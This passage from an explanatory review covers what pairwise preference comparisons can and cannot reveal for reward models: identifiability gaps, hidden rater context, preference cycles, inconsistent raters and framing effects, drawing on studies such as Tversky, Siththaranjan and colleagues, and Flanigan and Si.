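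A ranking is enough to pick the best of several finished summaries, but not to weigh risks. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of choosing between an action that usually turns out well but is occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre. Its method uses response times as extra evidence of how strong a preference is, since people tend to answer faster when they prefer one option strongly. Because some people are slower than others, it compares times only within groups, such as one rater's answers. In simulations, it matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data.

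Another way to measure distances is to offer people gambles. An analyst could ask the editor to choose between a guaranteed summary of middling quality and a coin toss between her favourite and her least favourite. Skalse and colleagues draw on a classic result that consistent choices of this kind determine a person's scores except for the zero point and the unit. The analyst still could not tell whether one person's unit is larger than another's.

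### Features that always vary together

Suppose that in every pair the editor judges, one summary is ten words shorter and has one fewer hedged claim. Her true weights are +1 for brevity and −2 for hedging, so the shorter summary leads by three points and she picks it 95% of the time. Two other sets of weights predict the same thing:

| Weights on brevity and hedging | Chance of picking a summary that is shorter and less hedged | Chance of picking one that is shorter but more hedged |
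|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 95% | 27% |
| (3, 0) | 95% | 95% |
| (0, −3) | 95% | 5% |

An editor who cares only about length and one who cares only about hedging would produce the same data as the real editor. So would anyone who weights brevity three points higher than hedging. These explanations differ only in their predictions for the last column, a kind of pair the real editor has never seen.

Software usually returns a single answer anyway. Analysts often add a small penalty for large weights, and the smallest weights that fit these choices are (1.5, −1.5). The analyst might then report that the editor cares equally about brevity and hedging, even though the equality came entirely from the penalty.

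Comparisons cannot determine the weight of a feature that never varies. If every summary gives the vote count, the editor's choices provide no evidence about how much she values it. Movva and colleagues therefore check which preferences a dataset can measure. Liu and colleagues explain that comparisons identify only those directions of the weights that affect differences in score. In an embedding of 4,096 numbers, some directions may never vary, and this may go unnoticed because nobody knows what they represent.

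About twenty choices between a short, hedged summary and a longer, blunt one would usually be enough to distinguish the three explanations in the table, while more pairs like the existing ones would not help. Someone would probably have to write the new pairs deliberately, because length and hedging tend to vary together in ordinary text.

### Axes with no special meaning

In a low-rank model, the scores depend only on the product of V, the shared table of latent dimensions, and w, a rater's weights. For any table R that has an inverse, an analyst can replace V with VR and each w with R⁻¹w, and get the same product:

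(VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw

Researchers often call this rotation, although R can also stretch or skew the axes. Suppose the columns of V are brevity, b, and hedging, h. The editor's weights are (1, −2) and her colleague's are (0, 1). Another analyst fits the same choices and gets the columns b + h and b − h. The editor's weights are now (−0.5, 1.5), because

−0.5(b + h) + 1.5(b − h) = b − 2h

and her colleague's are (0.5, −0.5). The second analyst might name the columns "short but hedged" and "short and plain", and report that the editor likes the second quality and slightly dislikes the first. Both models give every summary the same score for every rater, so no choice could show that one analyst has the right dimensions.

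The editor's overall direction, b − 2h, is the same in both models. Eldagla and colleagues point out that this holds for every rater's direction and for the space the columns span, so they interpret those instead of single columns. An analyst can also compare the directions to check whether two raters want similar things. However, even the directions are uncertain where features never vary separately.

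Extra rules, such as PCA's requirement that axes be at right angles or LoRe's ban on negative weights, can pick out one set of axes. Such a rule helps find the raters' criteria only if those criteria obey it.

Letting raters say more than "A" or "B" doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people answer that two options are incomparable, as when one way of driving is faster and the other is safer. Their model gives each option a separate score for each objective. Its predictions depend on the sum of the differences between the two options' scores and on how unequal those differences are. Swapping the speed and safety scores for both options therefore leaves the predictions unchanged, so a person still has to decide which score is which.

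### Hidden context

The same person may judge by different criteria at different times. Hidden context is anything that affects a judgement but is not recorded in the data, such as the rater's identity or purpose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show the effect of training a reward model on data that lacks this context.

Suppose the editor makes 60% of her judgements for the public digest and 40% for a page that lawyers read. Summary A is plain, B hedges once, and C hedges every claim. For the digest she ranks them A, B, C, and for the lawyers B, C, A. The record leaves out which page she had in mind, so an analyst sees only how often each summary wins:

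| Summary | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A wins a majority against each of the others, but a reward model trained on these choices gives B the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when every pair appears equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average win rate, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. B comes first because it always beats C. The analyst might conclude that the editor likes a little hedging, although she wants none in most of her work.

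The ranking also depends on which summaries the developers show her. If C made up less than a fifth of them, A would come first. As Pukdee and colleagues explain, when no set of scores fits all the choices, training finds the closest fit and gives more weight to pairs that appear more often. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of two others, even with unlimited data.

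The Borda count also rewards lying. If the editor wanted A to win, she could claim to prefer C to B in her digest judgements. B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A in first place with 60%. Anyone who inferred her criteria from these choices would get them wrong.

Pooling can also hide what groups of people want. Shirali and colleagues imagine that a third of raters strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. With the scores they assume, long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but pooled comparisons rank medium summaries first. An analyst might report that people prefer medium summaries, although two thirds of them strongly prefer another length.

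Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of responses by average score from pooled comparisons. They give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them prefer answers that leave out a grant for low-income students, so training removes information that the other users badly need. Ranking by average score would keep the information, because it helps a few people greatly and barely inconveniences the rest. However, the researchers warn that averages can give people with extreme preferences too much influence. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average score if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response.

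An even split is especially hard to interpret. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that when raters must choose and nobody records who they are, a 50/50 result fits at least three different situations:

| Situation | Two raters disagree | One rater gives a different answer the second time | Rater declines to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
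| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer might average out random variation, personalise the system if raters consistently disagree, and ask a different question if nobody has a preference. Saravanan and colleagues prove that distinguishing these three cases requires both repeating questions, which reveals consistent disagreement, and letting raters decline to choose, which reveals a lack of preference. They tested this only on simulated data and assumed that a rater's second answer does not depend on remembering the first. If the editor answered once for the digest and once for the lawyers, her change of purpose would look like random variation.

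Showing more than two responses at once can also help. If half the raters rank three summaries A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, as if everyone were guessing. But if raters see all three and choose the best, nobody picks B, while raters who were guessing would pick it a third of the time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports a related argument for collecting richer answers when groups differ in ways nobody has recorded. Community Alignment's choices among four responses may contain evidence of such differences, but an analyst who converts each choice into separate pairs loses it.

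Siththaranjan and colleagues also look for signs of hidden context in existing data. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each response, and they calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. One version of the model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. A low r² alone could come from ordinary noise instead of hidden context, but the drop on the combined data is good evidence of the mixed instructions. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) similarly suggests that when a single ranking predicts new votes poorly, it may be covering several types of user.

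Mixing the two kinds of judgement reduced safety. The researchers tested ordinary reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on both kinds scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained only on harmlessness judgements.

The most direct remedy is to record the context. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note that people agree on only about 65% of typical pairs, partly because the best answer may depend on context, such as whether a doctor asked a medical question. They used a GPT-4 model to write more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preference. Existing models often gave too little weight to the context, but training on these examples helped. They also prove that the error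 in a predicted preference is at most the error the model would make in the right context, plus the difference caused by assuming the wrong one. For the editor, an extra field for "digest" or "lawyers" would remove the second part, but only if someone had realised that the purpose mattered.

### When a gap matters

Skalse and colleagues offer a general test in which a gap is harmless if every explanation that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Rotation is harmless when a developer only wants to train a system, because it changes no scores, but not when the developer wants to show the editor a list of her criteria.

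Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much harm a gap could do by calculating the largest error that any explanation fitting the data would allow. In the example where brevity and hedging always vary together, suppose the analyst assumes only that the editor doesn't dislike brevity or like hedging. The editor's weights could then be anything from (3, 0) to (0, −3) along the line that fits her choices. If a new summary is ten words shorter than its rival and has one fewer hedged claim, all these weights give it a lead of 3 points, so the gap does no harm.

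If the new summary is ten words shorter but has one more hedged claim, its lead could be anywhere from −3 to 3. Lazzati and Metelli observe that most methods pick one explanation that fits and treat it as true. An analyst who picked (3, 0) would predict a lead of 3 and could be wrong by 6 points. Lazzati and Metelli recommend choosing the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, which here is a lead of 0, wrong by at most 3. That estimate makes either summary equally likely to be preferred, so it is mainly useful as a sign that the analyst should collect a different kind of data.

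Training makes such cases more likely because it changes what the language model writes. A reward model with weights of (3, 0) is consistent with the editor's choices, but it would reward very short summaries however much they hedged. The language model might then learn to write "Tram possibly approved", which the editor would hate.

Skalse and colleagues prove a related result for systems that act in several steps, such as robots. Comparisons give no information about the reward for events that could not happen in the environment where people made the comparisons. If those events become possible later, the learned reward for them depends mostly on the algorithm's built-in tendencies. With some other kinds of data, including expert demonstrations, even a small change in how the environment behaves can leave the reward almost unconstrained.

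Two sources of data leave less ambiguity together than either does alone, provided each rules out something the other allows. A few answers to "Would you publish this?" can therefore add information that an editor's comparisons of summaries lack. If the shorter summary is also the plainer one in a thousand pairs, another thousand pairs like them still won't show whether the editor prefers shortness or plainness.

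## Inconsistent answers and what they mean

An editor's answers may be inconsistent even when the analyst chooses the pairs well. She might pick summary A over summary B on Monday, then B over A on Thursday. Or she might pick A over B, B over C, and then C over A, a pattern called a cycle. Preferences that never form cycles are transitive, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

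Cycles and unstable answers can occur separately, since an editor could repeat the same cycle every week without changing an answer. But unstable answers can also produce cycles by chance. If she tossed a coin for each of the three pairs, two of the eight possible sets of answers would be cycles.

Accidental cycles are fairly common even when the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right. Suppose A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C. The editor then picks A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. If she judges A and B twice, she gives two different answers 39% of the time. If she judges all three pairs once, her answers form a cycle 13% of the time.

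One cycle is therefore weak evidence against the model. Repeated cycles are more informative, because the Bradley–Terry formula makes both directions of the cycle equally likely. If the editor judges the three pairs many times and nearly all her cycles run the same way, no set of Bradley–Terry scores can explain them.

### Why an answer changes

An editor who changes her answer may have misread a summary or pressed the wrong key, and she would take back the mistake if someone pointed it out. The other causes are harder to tell apart, because she gave neither answer by mistake.

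A person who gives inconsistent answers when comparing summaries A and B may be indifferent, having compared them and found them equally good. She may be conflicted, because A is much shorter but B gives the cost of the tram line, and she cares a good deal about both. Or she may never have formed a preference, because the summaries differ in some way she has never thought about. Survey researchers call an answer given in this last case a non-attitude.

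A small improvement to one option can help separate indifference from conflict. If the editor is indifferent, cutting one needless word from A should make her pick it. If she is torn between brevity and the cost figure, she will agree that the trimmed A is better than the old one, but she will probably still be torn. Philosophers have used cases like this to argue that two options can be unequal even though neither is better.

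*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of non-attitudes to the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A rater whose job is to pick a winner has even more reason to answer without having an opinion.

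### How a sensible rule produces a cycle

A cycle need not involve error or indecision. Suppose the editor has three summaries of the council meeting and cares about three things:

| Summary | Words | Hedged claims | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 1 | 3 |

An editor compares three summaries in pairs and picks whichever is better on more of her three criteria. From best to worst, the summaries rank A, B, C on brevity, B, C, A on plainness, and C, A, B on detail. She therefore picks A over B for brevity and detail, B over C for brevity and plainness, and C over A for plainness and detail. Her choices form a cycle, but she has a good reason for each and would make all three again next week.

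Clifford and colleagues used the same rule, majority vote, to apply written principles to a pair. Majority vote can produce cycles because it counts how many criteria favour a summary and ignores by how much. If the editor added up weighted scores for the criteria instead, each summary would have a total, and ranking by total can't produce a cycle.

In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May found people who seemed to choose whichever option was better on more qualities. He asked 62 students to choose, two at a time, between three imaginary marriage partners described by intelligence, looks and wealth. Each partner beat one of the others on two of the three qualities, so following this rule would lead to a cycle. The answers of 17 students formed one. Tossing coins would have produced about as many cycles, but roughly half would have run in the opposite direction, whereas all 17 ran in the direction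 the rule produces.

### Evidence on cycles in people's choices

The best-known experiment on cycles is by Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He offered people pairs of these five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 in 24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8 in 24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9 in 24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10 in 24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
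| e | 11 in 24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky showed each gamble's chance of winning as the shaded part of a disc rather than as a number, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. He screened 18 Harvard students, kept eight who seemed inclined to choose intransitively, and had each of them judge every pair 20 times. Most of the eight tended to take the larger prize when the gambles were neighbours, choosing a over b, b over c, and so on down to e. But between a and e they tended to take e, because its better chance of winning was easy to see.

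This is a lexicographic rule with a threshold, which psychologists call a lexicographic semiorder. People choose the gamble with the better chance of winning if the chances differ noticeably, and otherwise the one with the bigger prize. An editor would follow a similar rule if she chose the shorter of two summaries when their lengths differed by more than five words, and otherwise the plainer one. Given summaries of 12, 16 and 20 words, each plainer than the one before, she would pick the 20-word one over the 16-word one, the 16-word one over the 12-word one, and the 12-word one over the 20-word one.

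Because Tversky selected his participants, the experiment can't show how common such cycles are. Later researchers also questioned whether it had found many cycles. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne corrected the statistical test and found a significant departure from transitivity in only one of the eight participants. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, objected that Tversky's analysis had not allowed each participant to have a different true order of preference. Birnbaum (2010) ran new tests of the threshold rule and found that few people's choices fitted any version of it.

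In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and other data, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of individuals with intransitive preferences was lacking. *Risky decision making* (2016) also calls the earlier evidence indecisive. The debate continues, and in *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024) compare explanations in which people trade one attribute against another with explanations in which they don't.

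The question is hard to settle partly because a person can switch between several consistent rankings. Suppose the editor thinks of only one criterion each time she compares two summaries, and brevity, plainness and detail come to mind equally often. Each choice follows a consistent ranking, but over many repetitions she can still pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

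Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the answers "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If an editor switches between rankings, the percentages of the time she gives each answer therefore cannot add up to more than 200%. An editor who chooses the option that wins on more criteria can favor all three answers, and if she rarely makes mistakes, her total would be close to 300%. An analyst can tell the two apart by repeating each pair many times, although the editor may start to remember her earlier answers.

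*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) makes a similar argument about language models, which matters if a model acts as a judge. The researchers had seven models choose repeatedly between jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities and isotopes. In one dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly every case, a single ranking with random noise could not explain the inconsistencies, even when the wording and order of the question stayed fixed. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new choices better, though for Gemma 3 12B one ranking was enough on three of the four tasks.

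### What a single score does with a cycle

A reward model gives each summary one score, so it cannot represent a cycle. If the editor always picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and the three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives all three summaries the same score. The model then predicts a 50% split for every pair, as it would for an editor who chose by coin toss.

If one of the pairs is missing, the data show no inconsistency. Suppose the editor picks A over B 88% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. She would pick C over A, but nobody asks her about that pair. The model puts A four points above C and wrongly predicts that she would pick A 98% of the time.

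Some datasets cannot reveal a cycle in one person's preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), even if one exists. PRISM's participants placed several replies on a slider, and positions on a slider always form an order. In Community Alignment, the pairs from each choice all have the same winner, so they can't form a cycle.

A group of raters can have cyclic preferences even if no individual rater does. If three equal groups rank the summaries A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses these proportions to show why no scores fit. To predict a two-thirds preference, one summary's score has to be ln 2, or about 0.69, above the other's. The gaps from A to B, B to C, and C back to A would then have to add up to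 2.08. But for any set of scores they add up to 0, because the cycle starts and ends at the same summary.

Whether the cycle is visible depends on the embedding. If the embedding represents A and C identically, the reward model has to give them the same score. It then predicts a 50% split between them, which is wrong because C wins 67% of the time. But the cycle disappears. A beats B 67% of the time and C beats B 33% of the time, so the merged summaries tie with B on average, and equal scores fit that tie perfectly.

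Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable error always divides in this way:

avoidable error = average of KL(p ‖ p̃) + average of KL(p̃ ‖ σ(Δr))

Here p is the true share of raters who prefer one response to another, and p̃ is that share averaged over all pairs with the same embedding. Δr is the difference in score, and KL measures how far one probability is from another. The term with p and p̃ measures the information that the embedding loses. The other term measures the remaining error, including any cycles that no set of scores can fit. A more detailed embedding loses less information but can reveal more cycles.

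In the researchers' experiments with simulated raters, jokes and types of sushi, the lost information fell and the misfit rose as the embeddings became more detailed. The total of the two was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, which the researchers take as evidence that too much detail can hurt. But for an ideal learner the total can't rise, because a reward model with a more detailed embedding could ignore the extra detail and give the same scores. In the example with three summaries, the total is 0.057 per pair whether or not the embedding distinguishes A from C. Where more detail did raise the total, the cause was presumably limits on the data, the scores or the fitting.

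The division is still a useful warning for anyone inferring criteria. If an analyst simplifies the description of the summaries and an editor's answers then look more consistent, the analyst may have removed a criterion the editor was using.

### Several priorities in one person

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) traces some inconsistency to the way people hold values. Flanigan and Si study people helping to design a decision rule, such as one for allocating donated kidneys, but their argument also applies to comparisons of AI responses.

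It begins with the premise that a person may hold several priorities, each with real authority, and may be unable to settle every conflict between them. The researchers therefore add up the evidence for A and the evidence for B separately. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between these amounts, while Flanigan and Si also use the total. A person is indifferent if the total is too small, and in conflict if the total is large but the difference is small compared with it. Suppose the total has to be at least 0.25, and the difference at least a quarter of the total:

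| Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Difference | Total | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 | Indifferent |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 | In conflict |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Prefers A |

The Bradley–Terry model predicts a 50% split for both top rows. Flanigan and Si illustrate the difference between indifference and conflict with a runaway trolley. Someone choosing whether it hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich is indifferent, while someone choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers is conflicted.

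They next assume that some priorities concern a whole rule rather than a single case. An editor might want the digest to quote the council's supporters and critics equally often over a month. If one summary of the tram story quotes a supporter and another quotes a critic, she can't use this priority to choose between them until she knows whom the other stories quote.

In Flanigan and Si's simplest example, someone wants two equally valuable goods shared out fairly between two people. Whether the first person should get one good depends on who gets the other. If the second person gets the other good, it is fairer to give this one to the first, and if the first person gets the other good, it is fairer by the same amount to give this one to the second. Someone who answers about one good without knowing who gets the other has to weigh both possibilities, and they cancel out. Flanigan and Si prove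 that a priority that always cancels like this can't be detected from comparisons, however many the person answers.

The rule learned from the comparisons can be badly wrong. Suppose the person cares mostly about fairness and very slightly about their own family. Only the family preference shows up in the comparisons, so the learned rule gives both goods to the relative. Or suppose the person wants one recipient to get slightly more than half of the benefits over time. The comparisons favour that recipient every time, so the learned rule gives that recipient all the benefits.

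These results assume that people weigh equally everything the rule might do elsewhere. An editor who could see the rest of the month's digest would have a reason to choose the critic or the supporter. Recording what she saw might recover some of the lost information, as recording hidden context does. Without that record, a priority about the whole digest could look like random error. Flanigan and Si note that some such priorities can produce cycles.

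The last premise is that a forced choice hides any conflict the person felt, because an anguished choice and an easy one are recorded the same way. For evidence that people feel torn, the researchers re-examined 20 interviews about who should receive a kidney. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The researchers found signs of indecision in 18 of the interviews, and eight participants showed them in at least two of their three decisions. However, they counted hedging and self-correction as signs, and people also do both when they are merely thinking aloud.

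Someone could object that every trade-off has an answer, so no conflict is impossible to settle. On that view, the editor has a weight for the cost figure and a weight for brevity, and more thought would reveal them. Even if this is right, an answer she gives before doing that thinking may not reflect those weights.

### Simulated reports of indecision

Flanigan and Si used computer simulations to estimate how much forced choices matter and whether letting people say they can't decide helps. Each simulated person had five priorities, each concerning one known feature of the options, and the researchers repeated every test with 40 different sets of weights.

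They first made the simulated people choose even when they were undecided, while the learning program assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was correct. Some tossed a coin, some followed their most important priority that favoured either option, and some picked the option most like themselves. The estimated weights were wrong by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The effect on decisions was much smaller on average but serious in the worst case:

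| What undecided people did | Average loss in decision quality | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their most important decisive priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the option most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

A system can make good decisions most of the time while describing a person's criteria poorly. For example, when people fell back on their most important priority, the program overestimated that priority's weight in 38 of the 40 runs.

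The researchers then let the simulated people report indecision. They measured error as the sum of the mistakes in all five weights, which could be at most 2. At a moderate level of indecision, the error after 100 questions was 0.014. It was 0.16 when people had to choose and did so exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and 0.34 when the program discarded every undecided answer. Christiano and colleagues discarded the pairs of robot clips that people could not compare, so their method resembles the least accurate of these.

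Reports of indecision help because they show that the evidence on the two sides is nearly balanced or very weak, which rules out many sets of weights. The program needed only about 25 questions to bring the error below 0.05. Asking people whether they were indifferent or in conflict added almost nothing. At the highest level of indecision, however, idealised forced choices did better than the reports.

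Flanigan and Si acknowledge that the simulations may overstate how well their method works. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, while real raters might say "can't decide" to save effort. The program also picked the most informative questions as it went along, and reports of indecision may be less useful when the questions are random.

### Sorting preferences from other answers

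If raters have to choose, whoever analyses their answers has to work out which ones are meaningful. Ghafouri and colleagues divide answers into four types. A non-attitude carries no information about what the rater values, while a constructed preference carries some but depends on what came to mind at the time. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or from inattention, and a genuine preference reflects what the rater cares about.

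The researchers propose checking whether people give the same answer at different times, with different wording, and with the options in a different order, and whether they take similar positions on related questions. They treat an answer that changes over time as a sign of a non-attitude, and one that changes with the wording as a sign of a constructed preference. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" could still pass every check while judging something the developers did not intend.

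Ghafouri and colleagues applied the idea to PRISM, where some participants had rated the same reply more than once. They found 136 pairs of ratings by the same person that differed by at least 15 points although the prompts were nearly identical. In only 65 of these were the replies identical too, and in 44 the replies also came from the same model. They sorted these 44 by hand:

| Type of answer | Cases | Example | Ratings |
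|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement | 63 and 85 |

The sorting depended heavily on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content, so it is not surprising that all 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk were classed as non-attitudes. The inconsistent ratings could also reflect what each reply was compared with, because PRISM's participants usually rated several replies to the same opening prompt. A plain "Hi there!" might deserve 100 next to three poor replies and 10 next to three charming ones. The researchers looked only at inconsistent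 ratings, so the table can't show how common non-attitudes are.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful various prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. They treated people whose ratings varied less within themes as more consistent. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so developers could not easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

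The paper reports that removing highly inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by about 13 points. Both figures seem to overstate the effect. The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of raters, who gave higher harm ratings, and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half as much.

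The changed verdicts come from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% figure appears to combine both counts. Removing only the less consistent half would change about 11% of verdicts. Removing half of the raters at random would also change some close verdicts, so a comparison with random removal would show how much inconsistency contributes.

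The measure is also questionable because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 95 counts as more consistent than someone who gives a request for safety advice 10 and a request for instructions 95, although the second person may be judging more carefully.

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked 15 people to rate how harmful prompts were, using two pairs that the researchers considered equivalent but had worded differently. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points between versions, but the difference was statistically significant for only one pair. Two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with so large an average shift. In one pair, only one version asked for "detailed steps", so a careful reader might reasonably have rated it as more harmful.

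### The case for keeping inconsistent answers

Varying answers can be good evidence of a weak preference. If an editor picks A over B in 75% of repetitions, the Bradley–Terry model puts A about 1.1 points ahead, which may be exactly right. Occasional changes of mind show how far apart the scores are. Statisticians can also give each rater a separate noise level, so that erratic raters count for less but stay in the data.

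Ghafouri and colleagues accept much of this for constructed preferences. But they object that a noise model places a person with a weak preference and a person with none on the same scale. They also argue that some variation follows irrelevant features, such as wording or order, which a reward model could learn as if people cared about them. Averaging more answers does not remove an error that is always in the same direction.

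But removing inconsistent raters can also introduce error. In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters were also more lenient, so a developer who dropped them would get a stricter system. This would be a decision about whose view of harm counts, even though the developer might call it quality control. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether filtering or down-weighting raters improves the reward models trained on their answers.

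Filtering could also remove the people who weigh the most considerations. An editor who cares only about length will rarely change her mind, while one who weighs length against including the cost of the tram line may do so often. If a developer keeps only the first editor's answers, the data will look more consistent, but cost figures will seem not to matter.

Repeated questions would allow a more careful decision, but they take up raters' time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and say that reliably estimating one person's consistency takes 15 to 20 repeats. For the median rater in Community Alignment, repeating 8% of the comparisons would give only about five repeats. A rater would have to judge nearly 190 pairs to reach 15 at that rate.

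## How the wording and format of a question change the answer

An editor may answer a question the same way each time it is repeated, but differently when its wording or format changes. Repeating the same pairs in the same form would not reveal this, because her answers would look stable.

Researchers often use "framing" for any influence of this sort. In the narrow sense used here, a framing effect is a change in people's answers when the options stay the same and only their description changes. Order, response format and the other options on show can also change answers:

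| Effect | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The description of the same options | The screen labels a summary "9 of 10 facts confirmed" or "1 of 10 facts unconfirmed" |
| Order | Which option comes first | The editor reads the hedged summary before the plain one, or after it |
| Response format | The kind of answer | She picks one summary, or scores each out of ten |
| Comparison | What else is on show | She sees a summary beside a rival, or alone |

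Theories of rational choice assume that people's preferences should not depend on how the options are described or how the question is asked. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, calls these assumptions description invariance and procedure invariance. The Bradley–Terry model relies on both, since it gives each response a single score regardless of how the question is asked.

### Two descriptions of the same outcome

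Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Most of the students (72%) chose the certain option.

Another 155 students read the same story, but with the options described in terms of deaths. Under one programme 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. The programmes were the same as before, yet only 22% chose the certain option. Each student saw only one version, so the experiment didn't observe any individual giving different answers. But if the two groups were alike, the 50-point gap means that at least half of the students would have answered differently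 under the other description.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses, and that each additional life counts for less than the one before. So saving 600 people feels less than three times as good as saving 200, which favours the certain option. Losing 600 feels less than one and a half times as bad as losing 400, which favours the gamble.

The descriptions are equivalent only if readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean exactly 200. Someone who read it as "at least 200" had a good reason to prefer it. A rater who sees "1 of 10 facts unconfirmed" might likewise infer that the screen's designer considered the unconfirmed fact a problem.

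Sometimes one description of a choice is clearly better than another. In one problem, 150 people made two choices at once. Most took a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of $1,000, and most took a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices, which only 3% of people made, give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better whether they win or lose. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the combined gambles, all of them chose the better one. The disease problem has no such description to settle which choice is better.

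### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) changed the response format in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, using pairs of bets with about the same average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

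In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Anyone who prefers the safer bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

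Two more experiments tested whether the result depended on the details of the procedure. In one, 66 students stated the highest price they would pay, which discourages inflated prices. In the other, 14 students were reminded of their earlier answers and urged to reconsider, then played for real money.

| Experiment | Chose the safer bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safer bet higher |
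|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary money | 42.5% of pairs | 3.1% |
| Buying prices, imaginary money | 27.1% | 12.7% |
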